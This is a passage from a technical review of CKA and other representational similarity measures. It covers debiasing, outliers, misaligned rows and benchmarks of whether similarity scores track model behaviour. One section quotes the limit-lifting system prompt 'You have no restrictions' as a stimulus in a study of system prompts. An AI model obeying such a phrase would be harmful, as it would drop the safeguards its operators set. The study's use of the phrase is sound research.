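With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00001. A KL divergence of 0.001 nats then guarantees only that d² is below about 53,000. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are too loose to be useful in practice.

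They also compared the two distances as training goals for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher classified bird images, and a linear probe on its hidden states could also identify an attribute such as crest colour.

| | Class accuracy (per cent) | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe (per cent) | Mean CCA with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91 | 92 | |
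| Student trained on KL divergence | 93 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on squared logit distance | 92 | 72 | 0.99 |

With 33 attributes, guessing would be right about 3 per cent of the time. The student trained on KL divergence learned the classes and almost nothing else that a linear probe could find. Part of the contrast with the logit-trained students may come from how well training went, because those students also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher.

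### The missing guarantee from hidden states to outputs

These theorems all show when similar outputs force similar hidden states, but they leave open what similar hidden states imply about the outputs. Nielsen and colleagues address the reverse question and find that two networks can have a perfect mean CCA for both their hidden states and their readout columns and still produce different outputs.

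The earlier change of scale shows this, because multiplying one model's hidden states by 5 changes its output entropy but leaves both CCA scores at 1. For the outputs to be equal, the transformation of the readout has to undo the transformation of the hidden states, and two separate scores can't test whether it does.

The 2026 paper therefore introduces a measure that combines the hidden states with the readouts. The readouts determine how one model's hidden states would have to map onto the other's if the outputs were equal, and the measure is how far the actual hidden states depart from that mapping. Under the theorem's conditions, it is zero exactly when the two models give the same probabilities. It can show this because it includes the readouts, which CKA leaves out.

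Nielsen and colleagues also prove a bound based on the logits. The average KL divergence is at most d²/2, where d is the logit distance, so a distance of 0.1 guarantees a divergence of no more than 0.005 nats. Unlike CKA on the logits, this distance is sensitive to scale. It is 5.7 between (2, 1, 0) and (10, 5, 0), which differ only by a factor of 5.

### A proof that seems to point the other way

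Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information about the correct answer that the other does. This result is consistent with the example with the factor of 5 because, as they state explicitly, the networks' existing readouts need not give the same predictions. The predictions would match if each network had a perfect readout.

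Under the basic definition, two representations are similar if they contain the same information about the input. If the correct answer is a function of the input, it follows almost immediately that similar representations are equally informative about the answer. This is a weak requirement, because any network that gives every input a distinct hidden state keeps all the information. Two untrained networks with random weights could meet it easily.

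Almudévar and Ortega therefore restrict which predictors can read the representation. Usable information is the reduction in prediction error that a chosen family of predictors, such as linear ones, can achieve. If members of the family can convert each representation into the other without loss, and a conversion followed by a readout still belongs to the family, then any readout that works on one representation also works on the other after conversion. The two therefore have the same usable information for every task.

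A CKA of exactly 1 satisfies this condition for linear predictors, since each representation is then a rotated, rescaled and shifted copy of the other. Linear probes with unrestricted weights can therefore extract the same information from both. The factor of 5 is consistent with the theorem because a new readout with weights a fifth as large would recover the original probabilities. But the network still uses its old readout, so it assigns almost all the probability to one answer.

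Almudévar and Ortega tested the link on 58 image networks and 12,459 pairs of layers. They stitched networks together by feeding hidden states from one into another, and measured functional similarity as the combined network's accuracy divided by the receiving network's accuracy. As one representation came close to perfectly reconstructing the other, the chance that this ratio exceeded 0.95 approached 1. Many pairs with dissimilar representations also had high ratios. This fits the theory, because two networks can keep the same information about a task while discarding different details of the input. Like other stitching tests based on accuracy, this one could not detect differences in confidence.

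Almudévar and Ortega describe CKA as an empirical proxy that their proofs do not cover. They support its use only with a correlation. In fully connected networks, CKA closely tracked a reconstruction score based on rotation and rescaling, with an R² of 0.937. The study did not test transformers.

The proof also requires a lossless conversion. In the low-variance example, the best linear conversion loses only about 1 per cent of the variance, but the second network's readout uses that part.

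## How inputs, sample size and outliers move the score

With too few inputs, two unrelated representations can have a CKA of 0.98. If one class of inputs lies far from the rest in only one of two networks, the networks can have a CKA of 0.33 while giving identical outputs.

### Small samples

The small-sample problem comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix. Suppose X and Y contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, in N rows and P columns. Each diagonal entry of K is the inner product of a hidden state with itself, a sum of P squares, so it is about P. Each entry off the diagonal is a sum of P products that are as often negative as positive, so its square averages P. The N diagonal entries therefore add about NP² to the squared length of K, and the other entries, roughly N² of them, add about N²P. L has the same make-up. The diagonals of K and L always agree, while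 the products of the other entries cancel out, so

CKA ≈ NP² / (NP² + N²P) = P / (P + N)

For two random representations with 4,096 neurons each, this gives:

| Inputs | Standard CKA |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a version for layers of different widths:

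CKA ≈ 1 / √((1 + (N + 1)/P₁)(1 + (N + 1)/P₂))

One simulation compared two random matrices with 1,024 rows each. One had 1,024 columns, and the other had between 10 and 250,000. Standard CKA rose with the second matrix's column count. By the formula, it should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71, and it would approach 1 only if both matrices had many more columns than rows.

Real hidden states are usually less extreme, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The participation ratio, (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i², measures how many. It is 25 if the variance is spread evenly over 25 directions and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, gives the exact average of standard CKA when the rows of one representation are in random order:

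√(PR_X · PR_Y) / (N − 1)

Two representations with participation ratios of 25 would thus score about 0.025 by chance on 1,000 inputs, but 0.25 on 101.

### The debiased estimate

Since the diagonal causes the problem, the remedy is to leave it out. Set the diagonal of each uncentred Gram matrix to zero, let r_i be the sum of row i and s the sum of all entries, and replace ordinary centring with

K̃_ij = K_ij − (r_i + r_j)/(N − 2) + s/((N − 1)(N − 2)) for i ≠ j, and K̃_ii = 0

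The next step is to multiply matching entries and normalise as before. The result can be slightly negative, and it stays near zero for unrelated representations of any width.

Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with brain scans of people looking at 720 pictures. Standard CKA was only slightly higher when the pictures and brain data were correctly matched than when the brain data were shuffled. Debiased CKA was near zero for the shuffled data and small but positive for the matched data. It also reproduced a known pattern, in which early visual areas resemble early network layers. For magnetoencephalography, a second kind of brain recording, the debiased score showed no alignment, although the standard score had seemed reasonably high.

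*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that increasing a network's width or depth can inflate similarity scores. One likely reason for the effect of depth is that studies often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. The paper calibrates each score against a distribution obtained by permutation. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence between networks disappeared for global measures such as linear CKA, but there was still significant overlap in which inputs were neighbours.

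The debiased estimate corrects for having few inputs but not for recording only some of the neurons, which lowers the score. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives the size of this effect. If two populations have identical representations with a participation ratio of 300, and 200 neurons are sampled from each, the debiased CKA averages about 0.40 instead of 1. The paper's estimator corrects for both kinds of sampling and comes much closer to the true value, but is still slightly biased.

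The proof by Xiong and colleagues that CKA has no unbiased estimator also concerns neurons drawn at random. In their example, every neuron in the first network responds to the inputs in the same way. Each neuron in the second network responds in that way with probability p, and otherwise in a way uncorrelated with it. The true CKA is

p / √(2p² − 2p + 1)

The expected value of any estimator based on a fixed number of neurons is a polynomial in p, but the true value is not, so the estimator cannot be unbiased over any range of p. In an artificial network one can normally record the whole layer, which removes this obstacle. The three HSIC terms then have unbiased estimates, but a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally still biased. With thousands of inputs, this remaining bias should be small compared with the bias that debiasing removes.

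### Inputs from many categories

A large sample can still give a misleading score if its inputs fall into obvious groups. Take ten equally large categories. In each of two networks, half the variance separates the categories, evenly over the nine directions that ten category averages can span. The other half separates inputs within a category, evenly over 200 directions. If the networks arrange the categories identically but place the individual inputs in unrelated ways, the squared variances (in per cent) give

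CKA = 9 × 5.56² / (9 × 5.56² + 200 × 0.25²) ≈ 0.96

With inputs from only one category, CKA would be 0.

*Dogs aren't Cars*, a study behind winning entries in both tracks of a challenge at the ICLR 2026 conference, argues that this happens with real image networks. In one track, entrants had to choose 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models would disagree most. The score was 1 minus the average CKA over pairs of models. According to Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, picking strange or varied images fails because the models are all competent classifiers, so they agree on the difference between a dog and a car, and that agreement dominates the score. *Dogs aren't Cars* used only pictures of dog breeds, which removes the shared signal and leaves the differences within the category.

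In the other track, entrants looked for the models that align most closely. According to Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, a set of lightweight convolutional networks came first with 0.759, against 0.556 for the baseline. The team had expected vision transformers to win. *Dogs aren’t Cars* suggests that small networks lack the capacity for idiosyncratic representations and instead learn the category structure that any competent classifier learns. That is plausible, but small convolutional networks may also align because they have more similar designs.

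When CKA is used alongside a comparison of output entropies, its inputs should resemble those on which the entropies differ. Suppose two networks agree that a picture shows a dog, but only one is certain of the breed. Their CKA could still be near 1 on a test set of dogs, cars and furniture.

### Similarity already present in the inputs

Two photographs that are similar pixel by pixel tend to have similar hidden states in the early layers of any network, trained or not. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) therefore treat the similarity of the raw inputs as a confounder. They made two random networks by adding noise to every weight of a trained one, and compared the first layers on 20 images. CKA was 0.99 between the two random networks, but only 0.95 between the trained network and a version fine-tuned on the same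 kind of images.

Their correction starts from a third Gram matrix, K⁰, computed from the raw inputs. They subtract from each network's Gram matrix the multiple of K⁰ that fits it best,

dK = K − αK⁰

remove any negative eigenvalues, and compute CKA on what is left. The random pair then scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. With only 20 images and the standard estimator, the original 0.99 may owe something to sample size as well.

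A larger test compared a network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Cui and colleagues counted how many of these 50 pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 pairs did so with the corrected score. With standard CKA, either none or 14 did, depending on how they had randomised the networks. In the last four blocks, at most a few pairs did with either score. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks had learned different tasks, so their late layers may have had little in common. Still, the correction helps mainly in early layers, and an uncorrected score near the readout also needs a baseline from random networks.

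Davari and colleagues compared three networks of the same design. One had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, one had memorised random labels for them, and one was untrained. CKA between the first network and each of the others was high in the early layers, even though the networks' filters, the small patterns these layers detect, looked completely different.

### Moving one group of points

Davari and colleagues also prove how far CKA can fall when a whole group of inputs moves together. Take a representation, make a copy, and shift some of the points in the copy by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, nearly all the variance in the copy comes to lie along one direction, which records only whether an input belongs to the group that moved. The CKA between the original and the copy then approaches

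(share of the original variance that lies between the two groups) × √PR

where PR is the participation ratio of the original. For ten tight, equally spaced classes, PR is 9, and the difference between one class and the rest accounts for a ninth of the variance. Moving that class far away lowers CKA to 3/9, or 0.33. If the readout ignores the direction of movement, every output stays exactly the same.

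The direction can also be one that the readout uses, as long as the classes stay on the same sides of the boundaries between them. Davari and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, using the hidden states of 10,000 images, and moved one class without crossing any of its boundaries. CKA quickly fell to about 0, while the classifier remained more than 90 per cent accurate on both versions, although its confidence can still change.

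In another experiment, they retrained a network to produce any CKA heatmap they chose between its layers. The training objective rewarded matching both the target heatmap and the original network's outputs.

| Target for linear CKA | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9 |
| High between the first and last layers | 85.4 |
| High between all layers | 85.5 |
| Low between all layers | 85.4 |

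Davari and colleagues also produced heatmaps shaped like a Christmas tree and a goblin, from networks with accuracies of 85.5 and 85.3 per cent. When they plotted the last hidden layer of the network with high similarity everywhere, part of one class had moved far from the other images, much as in the theorem, although the objective did not require this. The experiment shows that a heatmap is a poor guide to accuracy. It does not show that output entropy stayed the same, because the reported results are accuracies. Davari and colleagues add that ordinary training may not produce such cases, and they advise the most caution when nobody knows how a model was made.

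### Very large activations in language models

Large outliers occur naturally in language models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two kinds. Massive activations are enormous single values at very few tokens, while outlier features are neurons with large values at most tokens. It reports 10 outlier features in one Llama 2 model and 25 in another, none of them in a dimension with massive activations.

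Maximum activation size varies a great deal between models. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas in Llama-3-8B they grow gradually to 30 or 40 in the final layers. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two principal components account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance there, but hundreds are needed in models with gradual growth.

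Outliers that two models share can push CKA up. Suppose one token in 100 is the start of a passage, and both models give it a hidden state of length 1,000. The other hidden states have length 30, spread over 100 directions, and are unrelated between the models. The start tokens contribute a variance of about 9,900 along one direction, and the rest contribute about 9 along each of the others, so

CKA ≈ 9,900² / (9,900² + 100 × 9²) ≈ 0.9999

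When both models have a long state at the start of a passage, the score mostly reflects that shared feature. If only one model has it and the two match exactly on every other token, CKA falls to about 0.1. Debiasing does not help in either case, because the outliers are part of the representation, not sampling error.

Changing the architecture may not remove massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the answer. The large start-token activation reappeared in that channel, from which the model decodes its output. CKA measured just before the readout can therefore have the same problem.

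One way to handle outliers is to remove them before computing CKA. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares a language model's hidden states on clean and altered text, drops the five neurons with the highest variance. This is reasonable when both representations come from the same model. Neurons in separately trained models do not correspond, so for those it is safer to remove the largest principal components or leave out the start tokens. The removed part may also matter for the output, which is a reason to report the score with and without it.

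### Rows must match

All these calculations assume that row i is the same input in both representations. Keshari's study of agents trained to play simple video games broke this assumption. To test whether an agent's hidden states differ between levels it had trained on and new levels, the study paired 1,024 frames from the training levels with 1,024 different frames from new levels. In the game fruitbot, one type of agent scored 0.144, against 0.023 with shuffled rows, which looks like strong evidence of similarity even though the paired inputs were different.

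Keshari then ran a control with 512 frames on each side, pairing frames from the same time step of different episodes.

| Frames compared | Same time step | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels and new levels | 0.259 | 0.040 |
| Training levels and other training episodes | 0.251 | 0.039 |

The score was almost the same whether or not the levels were new. It reflected how far into the game each frame was, so Keshari discarded the measurement. Comparing the score only with a shuffled baseline would not have revealed the error, because the score was well above that baseline.

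With language models, misaligned rows can be harder to notice. A typing error can split a word into different tokens and shift every later token by one place. *How Perturbations Propagate* truncates its texts to 128 tokens to get matrices of equal size, and acknowledges that its scores therefore mix changes in tokenisation with changes in the representation. The same problem arises when comparing two models with different tokenisers, or a base model with an instruction-tuned model if only one of them receives a chat prompt. Taking one hidden state per text, at the end of the same passage, avoids most of this misalignment.

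### What a reported score needs

A CKA score is hard to interpret without a debiased estimate and two baselines. The first baseline is the score after shuffling the rows of one representation. If the debiased estimate is not near zero after shuffling, something is wrong with the calculation. The second is the score between untrained networks of the same design on the same inputs, which shows how much similarity comes from the architecture and inputs alone. The report should state how the weights were randomised, because the method can change the result. In the third block of Cui and colleagues' networks, standard CKA separated all 50 trained pairs from random networks with permuted weights, but none from random networks with added noise.

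A reader needs to know exactly which layer the activations come from, including whether they were taken before or after the final normalisation layer. For a language model, the reader also needs to know the token position. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares 14 models, uses the last input token. Averaging over all tokens could give a very different score if the start token is an outlier. The report should also state how many inputs there were, which categories they came from, and whether the researchers measured output entropy on the same inputs.

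## Controlled tests of whether similarity scores track behaviour

Proofs and constructed examples show how poorly a similarity score can reflect the similarity of two networks' outputs, but not how often this happens in networks trained for ordinary purposes. To find out, researchers take many networks, measure how differently each pair behaves, and check whether pairs with higher similarity scores behave more alike.

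### Accuracy gaps between language models

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt introduced the first benchmark of this kind in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). They take the most accurate representation in a collection as a reference and compare every other one with it, using both a similarity measure and the gap in accuracy. They then evaluate each measure by the rank correlation between its scores and the accuracy gaps. The accuracy is that of either a linear probe on the hidden states or the whole model on unusual test data.

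Their simplest test deletes principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. If λ_i is the variance of component i, the CKA between the original and what remains is

√(Σ_kept λ_i² / Σ_all λ_i²)

so deleting small components hardly lowers it. As a yardstick, Ding and colleagues used the average distance between copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. CKA passed that distance only after they had deleted 97 per cent of the components. By then, a probe for the sentiment of a sentence had dropped from 80 to 63 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Procrustes distance passed its own yardstick at about 85 per cent, with the probe at 70, and PWCCA at about 55 per cent, with the probe at 75.

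The main benchmark varies the networks in several ways. These are the Spearman correlations for the language models:

| What varies | Behaviour | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe on question answering | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe on sentiment | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
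| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

CKA does best in the first row, where the collection includes every layer and probe accuracy changes greatly with depth. No measure does well in the last two rows, where whole models differ only in their random seeds. In a similar test of 100 small image networks and their accuracy on corrupted pictures, the correlation was also low, at 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes.

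The third row, which is more encouraging, covers 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on pairs designed to mislead them ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. The hidden states came only from ordinary sentences, but they still contained some information about failures on the misleading pairs.

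The benchmark also gives Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, which is easier to interpret. For CKA it is 0.685 in the first row and 0.084 in the last. This means that if we pick two representations at random, the one CKA rates less similar to the reference has the larger accuracy gap about 84 per cent of the time in the first row and 54 per cent in the last, where chance would give 50 per cent.

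### Divergence between predicted probabilities

In one of the ReSi benchmark's six tests, Klabunde and colleagues train copies of a network, usually ten, from different seeds. For each pair of copies, they compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities on each test input, average it over the inputs, and correlate that average with each of 24 similarity measures. Unlike an accuracy gap, this divergence responds to differences in confidence. The table gives results for one network in each domain. A positive number means pairs with more similar representations made more similar predictions.

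| Measure | GraphSAGE (graphs) | BERT (language) | ResNet18 (vision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| RSA | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| PWCCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |

The graph column makes CKA look better than the full set of graph results does. Over all ten combinations of graph network and dataset, CKA's correlation ranged from −0.25 to 0.58 and was significantly positive in only four. For GraphSAGE, the correlations on the other two datasets were −0.03 and −0.02. Ten networks make 45 pairs, but each network appears in nine of them, so a single unusual network can shift the result considerably.

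The correlation also depends on the behavioural measure. For the same BERT models, CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with the divergence but −0.06 with the accuracy gap, so a study that measured only accuracy would have found no relationship.

Klabunde and colleagues conclude that no measure is best everywhere. When differences in output matter most, they suggest neighbour overlap for vision, RSA for graphs and distance correlation for language. Distance correlation is a relative of CKA that uses plain distances between inputs. Across all six tests combined, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs.

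One reason for the modest correlations is that copies differing only in their seed behave much alike, which leaves little for a measure to track. CKA did far better in another test with larger differences, where ResNet18 networks were trained on labels that were correct, half random or three-quarters random. It separated the three groups perfectly, with the maximum score of 1.00. For the same kind of network on the same images, the correlation was only 0.30 when just the seed varied.

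### Fresh readouts on varied vision models

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested a much more varied set of 19 vision models, including convolutional networks, transformers and untrained versions of four of the designs. For each of 20 image datasets, which included sketches, silhouettes and faces, they trained a new linear readout on each model's hidden states and compared the models' answers. The average correlation between representational and behavioural similarity was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear predictivity (which measures how well a regression predicts one network's neurons from the other's) and 0.22 for CCA.

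These figures are good evidence that CKA and Procrustes track behaviour better than CCA does in a varied collection of networks. They probably overstate how well either measure would do on a set of competent networks, because untrained networks are easy to tell apart from trained ones by both their hidden states and their answers. With Procrustes, the average similarity between two trained models was 3.7 standard deviations higher than between a trained and an untrained one, compared with 0.6 for CCA. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they looked mainly at coarse distinctions and leave subtler ones to later work.

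Because it uses new readouts, the study measures what a linear classifier can learn from the hidden states, which is close to what CKA measures according to the derivation by Harvey and colleagues. Differences between the models' original readouts don't affect the results.

The behavioural measures are also mostly insensitive to confidence. All but one use only right and wrong answers or the pattern of errors. The exception is a correlation between predicted probabilities, which changes little with temperature. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (6, 1, 0) give entropies of 0.83 and 0.06 nats, but the correlation between their probabilities is 0.97.

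### Image networks and grid-world agents

Yellapragada (2020) asked this question in a master's thesis at New York University, *Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?*, before the first benchmark appeared. Yellapragada hoped to use hidden states to predict how similarly two networks would behave on a new task, without training either of them on it. That would work only if networks with similar hidden states reliably produced similar outputs.

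The first experiment used seven network designs trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Across pairs of trained networks, CKA and the Jensen-Shannon divergence had a correlation of −0.75, so networks with more similar hidden states tended to make more similar predictions. But many pairs with the same CKA had different divergences. Pairs of untrained networks had a divergence close to zero whatever their CKA, because an untrained network gives nearly the same probability to every class. Both outputs therefore have close to the maximum entropy.

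No pair of trained networks had a CKA above 0.8. To cover higher scores, Yellapragada compared networks with earlier versions of themselves, saved during training. Later versions had higher CKA with the final one, and divergence fell roughly linearly as CKA rose. The slope differed between the two designs, so the same CKA corresponded to different amounts of divergence.

The thesis's next experiments used agents in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. An agent starts in the top left corner of an empty grid and has to reach the bottom right, and its network outputs a probability for each action. Yellapragada trained agents by reinforcement learning on grids of four sizes and compared them on three. Each comparison used the positions that the two agents reached while playing, so that both networks received the same inputs. CKA was computed on the output of the last convolutional layer, which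 two more layers turned into action probabilities.

Over the 12 combinations of training and test size, the correlation between CKA and the divergence averaged −0.72 and ranged from −0.46 to −0.92. The slopes varied more, and a rise of 0.1 in CKA went with a fall in divergence of about 0.02 in one combination and 0.09 in another. A CKA of 0.8 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of divergence, even among small agents that all learned to cross an empty room.

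The last two layers may have had enough capacity to turn similar features into different action probabilities. To test this, Yellapragada narrowed the first of them from 64 neurons to 8 and measured CKA after it, so that only the readout layer remained between the measurement and the output. The average correlation improved slightly, to −0.78, and 11 of the 12 slopes now lay between 0.41 and 0.82. But many pairs with equal CKA still had different divergences, and in one combination the correlation was only −0.39. Yellapragada concludes that the capacity of the later layers may not be the cause. However, the change moved the measurement closer to the output and squeezed the features into fewer dimensions at the same time.

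### Opposite answers from the same features

In the last experiment, Yellapragada built pairs of networks that had almost the maximum CKA and disagreed by an adjustable amount. Both networks in a pair used the same frozen image network, pretrained on other pictures, to turn a photograph of a cat or a dog into 512 numbers. A different mask in each network set some of these numbers to zero, and a trainable layer produced the answer from the rest. Yellapragada trained one network on the correct labels and the other on flipped labels, so the second had to call every cat a dog.

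| Mask ratio | CKA | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Rank correlation of outputs | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.59 | −0.95 | 97.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.57 | −0.93 | 97.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.53 | −0.91 | 96.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.41 | −0.81 | 93.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.29 | −0.70 | 89.5 |

The thesis defines the ratio as the share of features left active, but accuracy is highest at a ratio of 0, so the ratio seems to be the share that the mask removes. With fewer features, both networks did worse at their opposite tasks and disagreed less strongly. A divergence of 0.59 nats is close to the maximum of 0.69.

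CKA had to be high here because it was computed on features before the mask, which both networks produced with the same frozen weights. The experiment is a trained version of the case in which the hidden states match and the readouts differ. It shows that such a pair can exist and that each network can be good at what it learned, but not that ordinary training produces such pairs.

In the thesis's illustration, one network outputs 0.1 for a picture and the other outputs 0.9. The answers are opposite but equally confident. Both outputs have an entropy of 0.33 nats, so the illustration isn't an example of different entropy either.

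### Different tasks over one map

Networks can also develop similar representations when they are not designed to share any computation. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities. Each city appeared in the questions only as a code number, without its coordinates. The seven tasks included giving the distance between two cities, giving the angle formed by three, and deciding whether one city lies inside the shape formed by others.

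Models trained on a single task reached high accuracy on it, except for one that failed to learn, but their representations of the cities differed. CKA between models trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48, excluding the failed task. When each model learned two tasks, CKA was above 0.84 for every pair of models, even those with no task in common. For example, one model might have learned to output distances and areas, and the other compass directions and "true" or "false". Their similar representations reflect the map that all the tasks depend on, and the score can't be used to tell which questions either model can answer.

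CKA was more informative about later learning. Park took a model trained on all seven tasks and taught it about 100 invented cities using one task at a time, then tested whether it could use the new cities in the other tasks. Transfer between two tasks tended to be better when separate models, each trained on only one of the two tasks, had a higher CKA. Distance, which had the least similar representations, gave no transfer. Pairing it with a second task usually gave worse results than using the better of the two alone. Park describes the link between CKA and transfer as a weak correlation that does not establish a cause. The models also had only six layers of 128 neurons.

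### System prompts

Some of the strongest evidence for CKA comes from comparing a language model with itself under different prompts. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 17 instruction-tuned models the same 100 questions with and without a system prompt, the text placed before a conversation to set a model's role or rules. They used 20 system prompts and measured the share of layers in which the average CKA between the two conditions fell below 0.95. To measure the change in behaviour, they used ROUGE-L, a score for how much wording two texts share in the same order, to compare the answers under different prompts.

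Across the 17 models, the share of altered layers and the change in wording had a Spearman correlation of 0.76. The correlation was still 0.65 without prompts that specify a format, which change both almost automatically. Usama and Chang also replaced the activations in the five most altered layers with those from the run without a prompt, and did the same for the five least altered layers. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing activations in the most altered layers had the larger effect on how much code the answers contained. This intervention gives better evidence than the correlations do that CKA can find layers that matter for behaviour.

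Behaviour varied less across models than CKA did. In OLMo-2-7B, prompts altered 69 per cent of the layers, and the average difference in wording was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. In SmolLM2-1.7B, prompts altered only 4 per cent of the layers, about one in 24, but the average difference in wording was still 0.49. A model can therefore have a CKA above 0.95 in nearly every layer and still write quite different answers.

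In the 14 smaller models, a linear probe could also tell which of five categories a prompt belonged to with at least 85 per cent accuracy at every layer, even those where CKA was close to 1. One reason, which Usama and Chang prove, is that for small changes to the hidden states, the drop in CKA grows at most with the square of the change. Halving a change can therefore reduce the drop in CKA to about a quarter, even if a probe still detects the change easily.

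They also report that safety instructions and the opposite instruction, "You have no restrictions", had almost the same profile of CKA across layers, with a correlation of 0.997, and infer that both use the same pathways. But each profile compares one prompt with no prompt. Two prompts could move the hidden states equally far in different directions and still have identical profiles, so the result does not show that the two instructions have the same effect.

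The study applies the standard CKA formula to the tokens of one question at a time. A question usually has far fewer tokens than a hidden state has neurons, which tends to raise the scores. This bias makes the 0.95 threshold hard to compare with scores elsewhere, but it matters less for ranking the models.

### Games between language models

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) asked whether similar models work together better. They tested all 276 pairings of 23 open-weight language models, including each model with itself. The pairs played four games that tested cooperation and did four writing tasks that tested novelty. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner had to guess the secret word. In another, both models could pay into a shared pot that grew by 30 per cent and was then split equally.

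Potter and colleagues average CKA over all pairs of layers, so even a model compared with itself scores below 1. The scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.92. Because every model appears in many pairs, they used a regression that accounts for some models being better players. The most similar pairs guessed about 66 per cent more words correctly than the least similar pairs. Similar pairs also earned more in the money games and produced less varied writing.

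The relationship between similarity and cooperation held after controlling for gaps in general ability and, in a separate analysis, for model size, model family, shared tokenisers and pairs of identical models. But in that second analysis, going from the lowest to the highest similarity raised cooperation by only 0.06 standard deviations. The early layers gave the strongest results, although they are furthest from the output.

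Cooperation is not the same as similar output. In two of the money games, CKA still predicted earnings after Potter and colleagues accounted for how differently the two models had played. In a third game, where players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, the difference in play explained the results, and CKA did not significantly improve the prediction. The study is good evidence that CKA contains information about how models interact, but it does not show that two models with a high CKA score make the same choices or have the same confidence.

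### Why a correlation can fail for a single pair

A strong correlation across many pairs can come entirely from differences between groups. Suppose half the pairs in a study consist of two trained networks, and the other half consist of one trained and one untrained network. Every pair in the first half has a higher CKA and a lower divergence than every pair in the second, but within each half the two measures are unrelated. The Spearman correlation is then −0.75. If ranks run from 0 to 1, their variance is 1/12. The difference between the halves' average ranks, 1/4 and 3/4, accounts for a variance of 1/16, or three quarters of the total.

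This correlation is as strong as the one for trained networks on CIFAR-100, and stronger than the one Bo and colleagues found for CKA. Neither study shows that groups explain its whole result. But in the imaginary study, CKA would be useless for choosing between two pairs of trained networks, despite the strong correlation.

Even without groups, a correlation leaves many exceptions. If the scatter follows a normal distribution and the Spearman correlation is −0.75, the pair with the higher CKA has the lower divergence in about 78 per cent of comparisons between two randomly chosen pairs. With the correlation of 0.30 that ReSi reports for ResNet18, the figure is 60 per cent. Prediction is harder still when both pairs have a CKA near 1, because their scores hardly differ.

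The correlations may also depend on how the networks were trained. In most of these studies, the readouts of both networks were trained on the same labels, so one would expect networks with similar hidden states to give similar outputs. That agreement comes partly from the shared labels, not only from the similarity that CKA measures. In the experiment with cats and dogs, Yellapragada flipped the labels for one network, and the two networks gave nearly opposite answers despite a CKA of 0.99.

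## Language models that score as similar and behave differently

The instruction tuning routinely used to make chatbots produces a milder version of Yellapragada's cat-and-dog pair. The tuned model starts from the base model's weights but answers many questions differently.

### Biased answers that turn into "Unknown"

*Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2024, revised 2025) compared the social biases of 30 language models. Its main test, BBQ, offers three answers to each question: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and "Unknown". In the ambiguous questions, the context doesn't settle the answer, so "Unknown" is correct and the other two answers both count as biased.

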